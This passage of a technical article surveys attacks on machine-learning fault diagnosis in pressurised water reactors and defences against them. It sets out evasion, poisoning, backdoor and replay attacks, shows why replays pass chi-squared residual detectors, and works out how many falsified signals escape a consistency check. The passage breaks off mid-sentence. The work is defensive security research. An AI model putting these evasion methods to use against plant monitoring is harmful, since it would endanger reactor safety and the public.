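# Adversarial and sensor-spoofing threats to machine-learning fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants

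## How learned fault diagnosis works and how its data can go wrong

Fault diagnosis in a nuclear power plant means working out from instrument readings what has gone wrong inside equipment that nobody can open and inspect. Control-room operators do this with alarms, written procedures and training. For more than thirty years, researchers have tried to help them with machine-learning programs that learn from examples how each fault appears in the plant's signals. These programs, called fault-diagnosis models, take plant signals and name the fault or accident under way.

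A fault-diagnosis model's answer depends on the readings it receives and the examples it learned from, and both can be wrong. A sensor can wear out, or someone can falsify a reading before it reaches the model or tamper with the examples before training. Sensor wear is an old problem in instrument engineering, while falsified readings and altered examples are computer security problems, but all three give the model data that doesn't match the plant.

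### Two leaks that look alike

The models described below diagnose faults in pressurised water reactors, which have two separate water circuits. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, the primary circuit carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, tall vessels in which hot primary water runs through many thin tubes and boils the water around them. The secondary circuit takes that steam to the turbine. Because the tube walls keep the two circuits apart, the secondary side normally holds little or no radioactive material. In another vessel, the pressuriser, steam above the water keeps the primary circuit at high pressure. Instruments throughout the plant measure temperature, pressure, flow, water level and radiation, and show whether pumps are running and valves are open.

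In a loss-of-coolant accident, primary water escapes through a break in the primary circuit. In a steam generator tube rupture, it escapes through a broken tube into the secondary circuit, because the primary pressure (about 154 bar) is more than twice the secondary pressure. The two accidents look much the same at the pressurizer. The water level drops, the steam above it expands, and the pressure falls. If the pressure falls far enough, automatic systems scram the reactor, shutting it down rapidly by inserting the control rods.

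Operators need to know which of the two they have, because a ruptured tube gives contaminated water a direct path to the atmosphere through the steam-side relief valves. The leak continues until someone identifies the damaged steam generator, isolates it and equalizes the primary and secondary pressures. The NRC's *Steam Generator Tube Degradation and Inservice Inspection*, part of a manual for its technical trainees, lists the signs of a rupture. Radiation rises on the secondary side, which generally allows the earliest diagnosis. Water also collects in the damaged steam generator, so the control system reduces its feedwater, and the steam flow out then exceeds the feedwater flow in. With a small rupture, though, this difference can be too small to notice against the very large normal flows, and the control system's corrections keep the water level similar to that in the healthy steam generators.

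How much time this leaves depends on the leak. At the Ginna plant in New York State on 25 January 1982, a tube burst at 9:25 in the morning and leaked roughly 2,800 litres a minute. The pressurizer level fell from 47% to 30% in about a minute, and the reactor scrammed at 9:28. Alarms for radiation, water level and the flow mismatch all clearly pointed to the same steam generator.

At Palo Verde Unit 2 in Arizona, a steam generator tube began to leak about 910 litres a minute on 14 March 1993. The operators soon suspected a rupture because a radiation monitor on one steam line had gone into alarm, but the alarm cleared shortly after the scram. Under their written decision tree, they checked only whether a monitor was in alarm when they reached that step, so they twice failed to diagnose the rupture. They isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the rupture, according to the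 NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993). Another monitor, on the condenser exhaust, was miscalibrated and showed only a sixth to a quarter of the true activity. It went into alarm after about an hour, but the plant's owner calculated that a correctly calibrated monitor would have done so after about 20 minutes.

Adding signals does not always make a fault identifiable. The NRC's *Issue 18* describes a staff analysis of a steam line break that causes a tube rupture or a small primary leak. The staff found that primary pressure and pressurizer level may change in the same way in this combined accident as in a primary break, a steam line break or a tube rupture alone. Primary temperature and secondary pressure distinguish some of these cases, but not the combined accident from a steam line break alone.

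Lesser disturbances are far more numerous than major accidents, and their symptoms are less distinct. Lee, Lee and Lee (2021), in *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis in a nuclear power plant*, count 82 abnormal operating procedures for the APR1400, a large South Korean reactor. Many procedures cover several causes, each with its own remedy, and many disturbances share symptoms and set off overlapping alarms. Telling them apart takes more than a thousand plant parameters, whereas a few dozen can be enough for major accidents.

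*Data-Driven Machine Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Nuclear Power Plants* (Hu, Zhou and Liu, 2021) describes the limits of two older automatic aids. Engineers first installed several sensors for the same quantity and compared their readings by voting, which exposes a bad sensor but is hard to extend to other equipment. They then introduced limit checks, which raise an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed value and so miss the early stage of a fault. Koo likewise argues in *Development of Nuclear Transient Early Warning System* that operators who wait for a reading to reach its set-point always respond late. Learned models are meant to detect a fault from the pattern across many signals before any one of them crosses its limit.

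### Three kinds of model

The most common fault-diagnosis model is a classifier. It learns from labelled examples, each a stretch of signals together with the name of the fault that produced them. In use it takes the last seconds or minutes of readings, scales every signal to a common range, and computes a score z for each fault it knows. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

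pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The fault with the highest probability is the diagnosis. The probabilities always add up to one, so a plain classifier has to assign all of the probability to the faults on its list, even when the real event is not on it. Some researchers have therefore added a "don't know" answer.

In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated normal operation, loss-of-coolant accidents, steam line breaks and tube ruptures, with 20 break sizes for each accident. They gave their networks two-minute windows of 26 signals. Accuracy ranged from 92.5% for a simple convolutional network to 98.8% for the most complex design. The four simplest networks often misdiagnosed tube ruptures, most commonly as loss-of-coolant accidents. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the physical similarity of the two accidents,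 since both breach the primary circuit. Another reason may be that none of the 26 signals comes from a radiation monitor, which usually provides the first evidence of a tube rupture.

Lee and colleagues' network reads 1,004 parameters arranged as a small two-layer image, with one layer for the present values and one for how they have changed over the past five seconds. On ten abnormal events and normal operation, it reached an F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, of 0.9975 out of 1. That score may overstate how well the network would diagnose a new event. Each simulated run yielded 25 overlapping samples, and the paper describes a test set drawn from the samples rather than from whole runs, so samples from the same run may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

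An anomaly detector learns only from normal operation, so it needs no list of faults. It calculates an expected value ŷ(t) for each measured signal y(t) and raises an alarm when the size of the residual, r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t), exceeds a chosen threshold. A forecasting network predicts each reading from the ones before it. An autoencoder compresses all the readings from one moment into a few numbers, then reconstructs the readings from them. This works on normal data because plant signals move together, so a few numbers carry most of the information. When a fault breaks the usual relations between signals, the reconstruction becomes less accurate and the residual grows.

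A low threshold may make the detector alarm at every transient (any period of changing plant conditions, including planned ones such as a reduction in power), while a high one makes it overlook slow faults. The detector also doesn't identify the type of fault, so designers often put a classifier after it. In *Machine Learning-Based Fault Diagnosis for a PWR Nuclear Power Plant*, Naimi, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained five small networks to reproduce the healthy behaviour of five plant systems from their inputs. They then passed the residuals and the readings to a range of standard classifiers, which sorted them into 20 sensor and actuator faults.

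A surrogate model predicts what the plant will do next. Physics codes that calculate the flow of water and heat can do this accurately, but often too slowly for an operator in the middle of an event. A surrogate model is a network trained to imitate such a code, and it runs in a fraction of the time. It often forms the core of a digital twin, a computer model updated with live data to match a real plant. Comparing the surrogate's output with the measurements also yields residuals, which allow it to serve as an anomaly detector.

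Nearly all the fault examples for these models come from simulators because real faults are rare. Fang and colleagues used simulation because real fault data are so hard to obtain. A simulator can produce as many examples as a researcher wants, all correctly labelled because the researcher chose the malfunction. Lee and colleagues generated 3,300 runs this way, on the type of simulator that operators train on.

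Simulated data does not fully match data from a real plant. Both data sets begin at full power, although plants also start up, shut down and run at part load. The simulated physics can also be wrong. NRC instructors warn trainees about simulated tube ruptures in which the pressurizer keeps filling after emergency injection begins. In some cases, a limitation of the simulator's pressurizer model caused this. Operators pick up such quirks too. In every tube-rupture exercise that the Palo Verde operators had practised, at least one radiation monitor was in alarm, and the NRC's inspectors thought the crew had learned to expect one. A classifier trained on the same exercises could easily learn to expect an alarm as well.

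### One reading on its way to the operator

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been developing an operator support system since 2022. The software advises control-room staff but does not act on the plant. Together, two papers describe its design in enough detail to trace a single reading, such as pressurizer pressure, from the instrument to the screen.

A sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal, the plant's electronics turn that signal into a number, and the plant's information system collects the number with the plant's other readings. The number then goes through four modules, which *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) describes in order.

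The first module, signal validation, uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that learns the range of likely data as well as how to reconstruct them. Readings that resemble the training data pass through unchanged. For other readings, the module checks whether the signal is sound and reconstructs it if necessary. An unfamiliar pattern may come from a failing sensor or from a real event that nobody simulated. If the module mistook a real event for a sensor failure, its reconstruction would remove the evidence before the diagnosis begins.

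The second module diagnoses the condition of the plant. KAERI's engineers are trying to make it less dependent on the simulator that produced its training data by testing knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, across several simulators. The third module uses the measurements and the diagnosis to project how the plant will behave, and from that estimates the time left before an automatic shutdown. The fourth suggests an action, drawing on the written abnormal procedures for a single fault. For several faults at once, where no standard procedure exists, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in this case on a model of the plant.

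Each module uses the output of the one before it, so errors carry forward. If the diagnosis module misclassifies a tube rupture as a loss-of-coolant accident, the prediction module starts from the wrong accident and the last module may recommend the wrong procedure. Everything on the screen would then agree, but this would be little evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) propose a display that shows operators the top diagnosis first and the other candidates, with their confidence levels, on request. It also shows the time remaining to shutdown, whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the relevant procedure, and any sensor that has failed validation. They propose this design because diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training data, react badly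 to faulty instruments, and lose accuracy when moved from a simulator to a real plant.

*Functional Requirements of an Intelligent Decision Support System Prototype in Korean NPPs* (Jang and Koo, 2025) specifies that the KAERI system takes no control actions and is a non-safety system, so the separate protection systems that scram the reactor do not depend on it. It switches to a safe mode if its performance falls below requirements. The engineers plan to collect data and train the models outside the plant, then install the finished software on servers inside it. Both places need guarding, because a flaw introduced during data collection or training would enter the plant as part of the approved software.

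### Where the numbers go wrong

The path starts at the sensor, which can degrade without anyone intending it, as the Palo Verde exhaust monitor did. A degraded sensor may be noisy, drifting, stuck, biased or silent. Naimi and colleagues write a biased sensor as s(t) = s\*(t) + ζ + b, where s\* is the true value, ζ is ordinary measurement noise and b is a constant error, perhaps from poor calibration. For drift, they replace b with an error that changes over time, as happens when a sensor corrodes.

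Sensor spoofing means deliberately making the monitoring system receive a reading that does not match the plant. One method, physical spoofing, acts on the sensor or its immediate surroundings. For example, a person who holds a hot cup against a room thermostat has spoofed it, even though the thermostat correctly measures the temperature of the air next to the cup. Checking the data line would not reveal the spoofing, because the value is already false when it enters the line.

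In false data injection, the sensor measures correctly, but someone replaces or alters the reading afterwards. For example, a flow meter registers 100 units and the database receives 80. Comparing the database with the instrument's own dial would expose the injection, but it would not expose spoofing that makes the instrument itself misread. Voting among duplicate sensors helps against one faulty or spoofed instrument, but not if the attacker can alter all the duplicate readings downstream, where their signals run together.

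A replay attack is a form of false data injection that uses real plant data. The attacker records sensor readings during, say, an hour of uneventful operation and later feeds them back in place of the live readings. The replayed values are realistic and consistent with one another because the plant produced them together, but they are from the wrong time. An anomaly detector that checks whether the signals look normal will therefore accept them.

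An evasion attack changes a model's input while the model is in use, causing a wrong output. This category overlaps with the previous ones, because it is defined by the effect on the model rather than the attacker's route. An attacker can, for example, use false data injection to carry out an evasion attack. But machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for an attack that makes the smallest change that works, and most false data do not fit that definition. Chae and colleagues formulate it as a search for an altered input x′ that keeps the distance d(x, x′) from the true input x as small as possible while changing the model's answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Suppose a classifier gives 52% to a tube rupture and 48% to a loss-of-coolant accident. A shift in the signals too small for any operator to notice could reverse that order. An attacker searches for such a shift, while a degraded sensor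 might produce it only by chance.

The last two occur during training. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data so that the trained model makes errors. If a saboteur relabels a share of the simulated tube ruptures as loss-of-coolant accidents, the model will learn to make the same mistake, even when sensor readings are accurate. Crude poisoning like this lowers the model's test scores if the test data are clean, so a careful developer should notice it.

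A backdoor is a form of data poisoning designed to escape notice. The attacker adds a chosen pattern Δ to some of the training examples and gives them the label the attacker wants, so (x, y) becomes (x + Δ, y′). The model learns its ordinary task well but also learns to output y′ when Δ is present. It passes its acceptance tests because they don't include Δ, and errs only when the pattern appears in the input. The attacker must therefore intervene once during training and again in the running plant to produce the pattern, unless it occurs there naturally. An evasion attack requires intervention only in the running plant, but it is limited to the weaknesses the model already has.

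### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker may try to make a diagnosis system miss a fault, report one that does not exist, or misidentify a real one. Hiding a fault delays the operators' response, which in a tube rupture lets more contaminated water leak through the broken tube. An invented fault may cause an unnecessary shutdown, and after a few of these the staff may stop trusting the system. Misidentification is the subtlest of the three, because the operators know that something has happened and respond to it, possibly with the wrong procedure. Chae and colleagues, who planned a set of attack experiments on the KAERI diagnosis module, worry most about a wrong diagnosis delivered with high confidence. They are interested in small changes to the data because heavy manipulation would make operators suspicious.

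The difficulty of each of an attacker's aims depends on the model. An anomaly detector cannot be made to misidentify a fault, because it does not identify faults by name. Hiding a fault from it requires keeping every residual under the threshold while the plant moves away from normal. Making it report a fault that does not exist is much easier, since almost any odd reading is enough.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal weights, and can calculate which change to the input will mislead it most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe inputs and outputs. Chae and colleagues exclude white-box attacks from their plan because they consider them highly unlikely for nuclear plant software. That assumption is reasonable for outsiders but less safe for insiders or suppliers. The distinction is also blurred, because an attacker without the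 model can train a substitute and hope that inputs that deceive the substitute will also deceive the original. Adaptive attackers are the hardest to defend against because they also know the defence and design the attack to pass it. A detector that catches every attack in a study may have been tested only against attackers who did not know about it.

Knowing how a model works does not give an attacker access to its data, and someone with access, such as an instrument technician, may know nothing about neural networks. Physical spoofing requires presence at the sensor, injection and replay require a position in the data path, and poisoning requires the ability to alter the training data, which are outside the plant in KAERI's arrangement. Many attack experiments assume the attacker already has the necessary access, so their results show how fragile the model is but not how likely an attacker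 is to gain that access.

It is often impossible to tell an attack from an accident using only the model's inputs. A constant error of 2% looks the same whether it comes from poor calibration or an intruder. Jang and Koo put adversarial attacks and the natural ageing and drift of sensors under a single robustness requirement, which is reasonable insofar as they can produce the same inputs. But an attacker can choose the error that the model handles worst, whereas natural drift doesn't depend on the model. A model that tolerates a lot of random noise may therefore still fail under attack.

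## Theory: when a small change misleads a model and when a false signal goes unnoticed

An attack can mislead a fault-diagnosis model where random noise does not, because the attacker can make many tiny errors push the model's output in the same direction, whereas random errors mostly cancel. Simple arithmetic shows how this works and how much the physical links between signals limit it. Detecting the false readings is a separate problem, which control engineers have studied mathematically, particularly for replay attacks.

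### The size of a change

Let x be the list of n readings that a classifier receives. Engineers usually standardise them first, which means subtracting each signal's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a change of 1 means the same thing for a temperature as for a flow. Let δ be the list of changes that an attacker makes. The evasion problem that Chae and colleagues set out is then to find the smallest change that alters the answer:

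minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which researchers commonly measure in three ways:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of signals for which δᵢ ≠ 0

The L∞ size is the largest change to any one signal. A limit on it describes an attacker who can reach every signal but does not want any trend line to look odd. The L0 size is the number of altered signals, so a limit on it describes an attacker who can reach only a few signals but may change them a great deal. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and altered signals, and a limit on it allows either one fairly large change or many small ones.

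In image research, an L∞ or L2 limit makes sense because anyone who holds an image file can change every pixel. Plant signals travel through different instruments, cables and cabinets, so an L0 limit, which caps the number of inputs changed, is often closer to the attacker's real difficulty. A study that lets the attacker alter every input is best read as a worst case.

### Why many small shifts add up

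Searching for the smallest harmful change is slow for a large network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a shortcut that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. For each input, the gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction raises the loss and how steeply. The method keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and moves every input by the same small amount ε, so the L∞ size of the change is ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes an L2 version, which divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so the inputs with the most influence on the loss move furthest.

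An invented linear example shows why the method is powerful. Suppose a model chooses between two accidents by the sign of a score, w·x + b, computed from 20 standardised signals. Each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, with some of each. The current readings give a score of +0.5, so the score must fall by more than 0.5 to change the model's answer.

If each signal moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 20 × 0.1 × ε, or 2ε. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations in every signal uses up the margin, and any larger shift flips the diagnosis. An attacker who can reach only five signals must move each by one standard deviation. An attacker who can reach only one must move it by 5 standard deviations, which an ordinary limit check has a good chance of catching.

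Random noise of the same size does far less. If each signal has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the pushes partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is

0.25 × 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.11

The margin is about 4.5 times that. Noise would flip the answer in roughly four readings in a million, or once every three days at one reading a second, whereas a deliberate shift slightly above 0.25 flips it every time.

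If a linear model weights its n inputs equally, the worst shift moves its score √n times as far as typical independent noise of the same size. That factor is about 5 for the 26 signals in Fang and colleagues' study and about 32 for the 1,004 parameters in Lee and colleagues'. Neither study's network is linear or has equal weights, so these factors are only rough guides, but they explain why passing a random-noise test is weak evidence that a model can resist attack.

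Sensor errors are not always independent, because several instruments may share a power supply or a calibration mistake and drift together. Even then, the drifts have to match the signs of the weights for their effects on the score to add up. If ten of the 20 weights are positive and ten are negative, an equal upward drift in every signal leaves the score unchanged.

For a linear model like this one, the gradient-sign step is exactly the most damaging change of a given L∞ size. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training that network on images with random noise of the same size barely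 helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training it on attacked images lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

These shifts are large, even though a person can still read the digits. In *Evasion Attacks*, an educational study of a small digit classifier, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) found that the one-step attack reduced accuracy from 98.6% to only 95.0% at ε = 0.05, but to 60.2% at ε = 0.15. An iterated attack, which takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time while staying within the same limit, reduced accuracy to 32.5% at ε = 0.15. Resistance to the one-step attack is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust, and an attack result means little without the size of the change.

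Researchers disagree about how far the linear argument explains deep networks. Many such networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and Goodfellow and colleagues' account works best if the original and altered inputs lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they typically lie on different pieces, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more edges than a random direction does. The gradient-sign method still works on these networks, but dividing the margin by the gradient at one point, as in the example above, does not give a guaranteed safe distance.

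The basic attack is white-box because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note that different networks trained for the same task often misclassify the same altered inputs, so a black-box attacker may have some success using a substitute model.

### What the plant's physics rules out

Someone can change one pixel of an image without touching its neighbours. Plant signals are tied together. If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise, and the tank's cross-section fixes how fast:

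area × (rate of change of level) = inflow − outflow

An attacker who falsifies the level alone breaks this equation, and a program that compares the three readings can raise an alarm. To stay believable, the attacker has to solve a harder problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖c(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ

Here c measures how badly the readings violate the known relations, and τ is the violation that the checker allows because real instruments are noisy. The relations also cover changes over time, such as the fact that a large tank cannot empty in a second. If a model reads two minutes of signals, a checker can test whether the readings obey these relations over the full two minutes.

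The invented example shows how much this constraint can help. Suppose the 20 signals form ten pairs, and physics forces the two signals in each pair to move together by the same amount. The two weights have the same sign in five pairs and opposite signs in the other five. Any believable change to an opposite-signed pair cancels in the score, so the attacker can use only ten signals, and the shift needed rises from 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations. If all ten pairs had opposite signs, no believable change could flip the answer, but if none did, the constraint would give no protection.

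So the benefit depends on the model as well as the plant. Training may also leave a model with large weights in physically impossible directions, because consistent training data never vary in those directions and so cannot correct the weights. A consistency check placed before the classifier removes exactly the inputs that vary in those directions.

Engineers can write the relations down or learn them from data. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026), a report on a US nuclear project, describes learned detectors combined with PRO-AID, a program that uses conservation laws and analytical redundancy, meaning that it relates measured quantities to one another through equations. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, analyse a check learned by principal component analysis, a standard technique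 that finds the few patterns in which signals normally vary together. The check measures the part of a reading that these patterns cannot reproduce and raises an alarm when its squared size exceeds a limit Q.

Their analysis puts a number on the room this leaves for false data. If the attacker controls a given set of signals, the largest change that can be certain to stay under the limit, counting the attacker's contribution alone, satisfies

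‖a‖ ≤ √Q / σ

where σ measures how much of the least visible change to those signals ends up in the leftover. A check on 20 signals that keeps eight normal patterns has 12 leftover directions. An attacker who controls 12 signals or fewer will, in general, leave some trace. With 13 or more, there is always some combination of changes that leaves none, whatever its size.

The guarantee below that limit can offer no practical protection. For a simulated chemical plant, Ma and colleagues found that σ had already shrunk to about 0.00001 when the attacker controlled as many signals as there were leftover directions, so changes of around 100,000 standard deviations could go undetected. A second statistic closes this gap by measuring how far the readings have moved along the normal patterns. A false state that keeps all the usual relations but lies far outside the usual range therefore still raises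 an alarm. Modest changes along normal patterns can still go undetected.

A harder problem for consistency checks in fault diagnosis is that real faults also break the normal relations between measurements. A leak makes the measured inflow and outflow disagree with the level. A checker that discarded every inconsistent reading would also discard the evidence of the leak, which is the same danger as in the signal-validation module of the KAERI system. Small inconsistencies are hard to use as evidence of either a fault or false data. The flow mismatch from a small tube rupture can be hidden by the normal flows, and a tolerance wide enough to avoid false alarms there also lets false data within that tolerance go unnoticed.

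False readings can also obey the laws of physics while showing a different accident from the one taking place. A good simulator generates readings that satisfy the conservation laws, so they can be consistent with each other but not match the real plant. Detecting them requires some link between the readings and the plant's current state.

### The residual and the chi-squared test

The classic detector in control engineering compares each new reading with a prediction from a mathematical model of the process. In the linear version, which Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, use for their survey, two equations describe the plant:

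xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Following the convention in this field, x now denotes the plant's true internal state, which nobody observes directly, and y is the list of sensor readings. The control input, such as a command to a valve, is u. The matrices A and B describe how the current state and input produce the next state, and C describes how the sensor readings depend on the state. Random disturbances to the process (w) and to the measurements (v) follow bell curves of known width.

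A Kalman filter estimates the state by alternating two steps. It uses the model and the latest control input to predict the next state, x̂ₖ, and then corrects the prediction in proportion to the residual:

rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ

When the model is right and the readings are genuine, the residual is pure noise, with an average of zero and a covariance matrix S that engineers can calculate in advance. The chi-squared detector adds up the squared residuals over the last N readings, scaled by their normal spread:

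gₖ = Σ rᵢᵀ S⁻¹ rᵢ, for i from k − N + 1 to k

The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. With m sensors and no attack, g follows the chi-squared distribution with mN degrees of freedom, so its average is mN, and a table gives the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate.

For one sensor and one reading at a time, g is the square of the residual, measured in standard deviations. A threshold of 10.8 gives a false alarm on 0.1% of readings, or about 86 a day at one reading a second. A usable detector therefore needs a higher threshold or must require several exceedances in a row, and either choice makes small deviations harder to detect.

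### Why a recording passes the test

Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, asked when the chi-squared test can detect a replay attack. In their model, the attacker records sensor readings while the system runs steadily, then later plays them back while disturbing the plant through its control inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant's dynamics, only that conditions should be steady. They assume a linear system with Gaussian noise and a controller that calculates each command from a Kalman filter's estimate.

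Their result turns on one matrix, which combines the plant, the controller gain L and the filter gain K:

M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

If M is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any starting value towards zero, the alarm rate during the replay converges to the ordinary false-alarm rate, so the alarms carry no information about the attack. If M is unstable, the detection rate converges to one.

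The reason fits in a few lines. Write x̂′ for the filter's predictions at the time of the recording and x̂ for its predictions during the replay. The filter and the controller process the same readings by the same rules on both occasions, so the difference between the two predictions, eₖ = x̂ₖ − x̂′ₖ, follows

eₖ₊₁ = M eₖ

The residual during the replay is the old residual minus C eₖ. As eₖ shrinks, the residual approaches the old one, which came from a healthy plant. If M were the single number 0.8, about 11% of the initial difference would remain after ten readings and 1% after twenty. The attacker's changes to the real plant during the replay don't appear in these equations, because the readings that would have revealed them no longer reach the filter.

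The defender has the best chance of detecting a replay at its start, before e has faded, and a recording made at a different power level produces a larger jump at that point. Whether the replay goes unnoticed depends on the whole control loop, so engineers could in principle choose gains that make M unstable. Mo and Sinopoli treat this as a trade-off, because it moves the controller away from its best performance. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) repeats the argument for controllers with internal memory and also concludes that, without a countermeasure, the detector is useless once the initial difference has died away.

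The same argument applies even more simply to a learned anomaly detector. Suppose a forecasting network predicts the next reading of every signal from the previous 60. After 60 replayed readings, its inputs and the value it checks all come from the recording, so its residuals are identical to those it would have produced when the attacker made the recording. The detector can therefore catch the replay only at the join between live and recorded data. If the attacker replays only some signals, their relationships with the live signals break as soon as plant conditions change, and a multi-signal detector may detect the mismatch.

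### Watermarking the control input

Mo and Sinopoli's countermeasure gives every moment a signature that an old recording cannot contain. The controller adds a small random signal to each command:

uₖ = u*ₖ + Δuₖ

Here u* is the best command and Δu is the watermark, which has an average of zero so that it does not push the plant in any one direction. The defender generates the watermark, so the filter can include its effect in each prediction, and the residual in normal operation looks the same as it would without the watermark. During a replay, the readings contain the plant's response to an old watermark, so they do not match the prediction, which includes the response to the current one. The mismatch continues because each new command includes a new random value.

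Liu and colleagues give the size of the effect. Without an attack, each reading adds m to g on average. During a replay, the average contribution rises to

m + 2 tr(CᵀS⁻¹CU), where U = MUMᵀ + BQBᵀ

Q is the watermark's covariance, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor 2 appears because the difference between the readings and the prediction contains two watermarks, the old one from the readings and the new one from the prediction.

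The price is worse control. Engineers often measure control performance by a cost J that penalises both departures from the target state and large commands. The watermark raises it by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀGB)Q]

where V is the penalty on commands and G reflects the long-run cost of disturbing the state. Both the gain in detection and the loss in control are proportional to Q, so a watermark with twice the variance detects twice as strongly and costs twice as much. A good design can choose which inputs to disturb so as to get the most detection for a given cost, but the cost does not go away.

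A defender can still detect a replay with a weak watermark by testing more readings. For one sensor with M = 0.5, B = C = 1 and a watermark whose variance is a tenth of the residual's, the average contribution to g per reading rises from 1 to about 1.27 during a replay. Over 100 readings, g rises from 100 to 127 on average, but its normal standard deviation is 14, so many replays would go undetected. Over 400 readings, which take four times as long to collect, g rises from 400 to 507 on average against a normal standard deviation of 28, a clear difference.

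Sampling more often can make a replay attack harder to detect. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that, for a watermark of bounded strength, the detector loses all ability to detect a replay as the interval between samples goes to zero, because each random push is then too brief to move the plant. Very long intervals make control worse, so the best interval is somewhere in between.

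The cost J leaves out things that would matter to a nuclear plant's owner, such as valve wear and the need to justify deliberate disturbances to a regulator. Operator support systems such as KAERI's most need the protection, but they take no control actions and so have no commands to watermark. The plant's own controllers would have to produce the watermark signal and share it with the detector over a path the attacker cannot read.

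Watermarking works well against an attacker who only has a recording but much less well against an adaptive one, because it depends on the watermark staying secret and the attacker not knowing the plant. An attacker who knows the model and sees the commands can calculate how the sensors should respond to the current watermark and inject that response. Liu and colleagues cite work by Rubio-Hernán and others in which the basic scheme fails against such attackers. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues similarly find in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that detectors that only observe can be ineffective against an attacker with model knowledge and access to some of the inputs and outputs.

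One variant avoids the loss of control performance by marking the sensor readings instead of the commands. Each reading passes through a coding filter, and a matching filter at the other end recovers the true value before the controller uses it. Liu and colleagues report that this can also help identify which sensor's readings the attacker has replayed. But the method requires trusted equipment at every sensor and does not protect against physical spoofing.

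### Telling a replay from an ordinary fault

A watermark alarm means that the readings do not match the model. A leaking pipe or a biased sensor can trigger the same alarm as an attack but needs a different response. Smidts, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats*, warn that an attacker could disguise an attack as a component failure so that operators carry out their well-rehearsed response to that failure, which might make things worse.

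Zhao and Smidts (2020), in *A control-theoretic approach to detecting and distinguishing replay attacks from other anomalies*, addressed this problem for nuclear power plants by adding a second chi-squared detector to Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. The added detector classifies an anomaly as a replay or as something else. A single alarm shows only that something is wrong, but two tests that respond differently to the two causes can together indicate which one is present. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) still described separating replays from sensor bias faults as an open problem, and proposed a watermark designed to do so.

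No amount of cleverness with the readings alone can settle every case. Ma and colleagues prove what they call an observational-equivalence limit, and Bayes' rule shows why it holds. If an attack and a sensor fault would produce the readings y with equal probability, then

P(attack | y) / P(fault | y) = P(attack) / P(fault)

When an attack and an innocent fault would produce identical readings, the readings can't change the odds of one against the other. Ma and colleagues checked their software against this by copying simulated attack data exactly and labelling the copies as innocent faults. For example, they relabelled a replay attack as a data buffer that had stopped updating. Their classifier did no better than chance on these pairs, as must happen when the data are identical. In their main experiment, which separated process faults from simulated attacks on the readings, the method scored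 0.87 and 0.90 on two simulated systems, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A watermark adds information that the readings lack, because the defender knows which random signal went in. It can show that the data are old but not why, since a frozen buffer and a replay both deliver genuine readings from the past. To find the cause, operators need other evidence, such as maintenance records or network traffic. Smidts and colleagues' classifier used network and control data alongside the physical measurements, all collected with separate equipment hidden from the monitored system.

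### Detecting the attack before it does harm

An alarm is useful only if it comes in time. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, build this into their definition of success. They write ΔX(t) for the difference between the false readings and the true ones. Let D be the smallest deviation that the detector can register and H the smallest that causes harm. The defender has successfully detected an attack when

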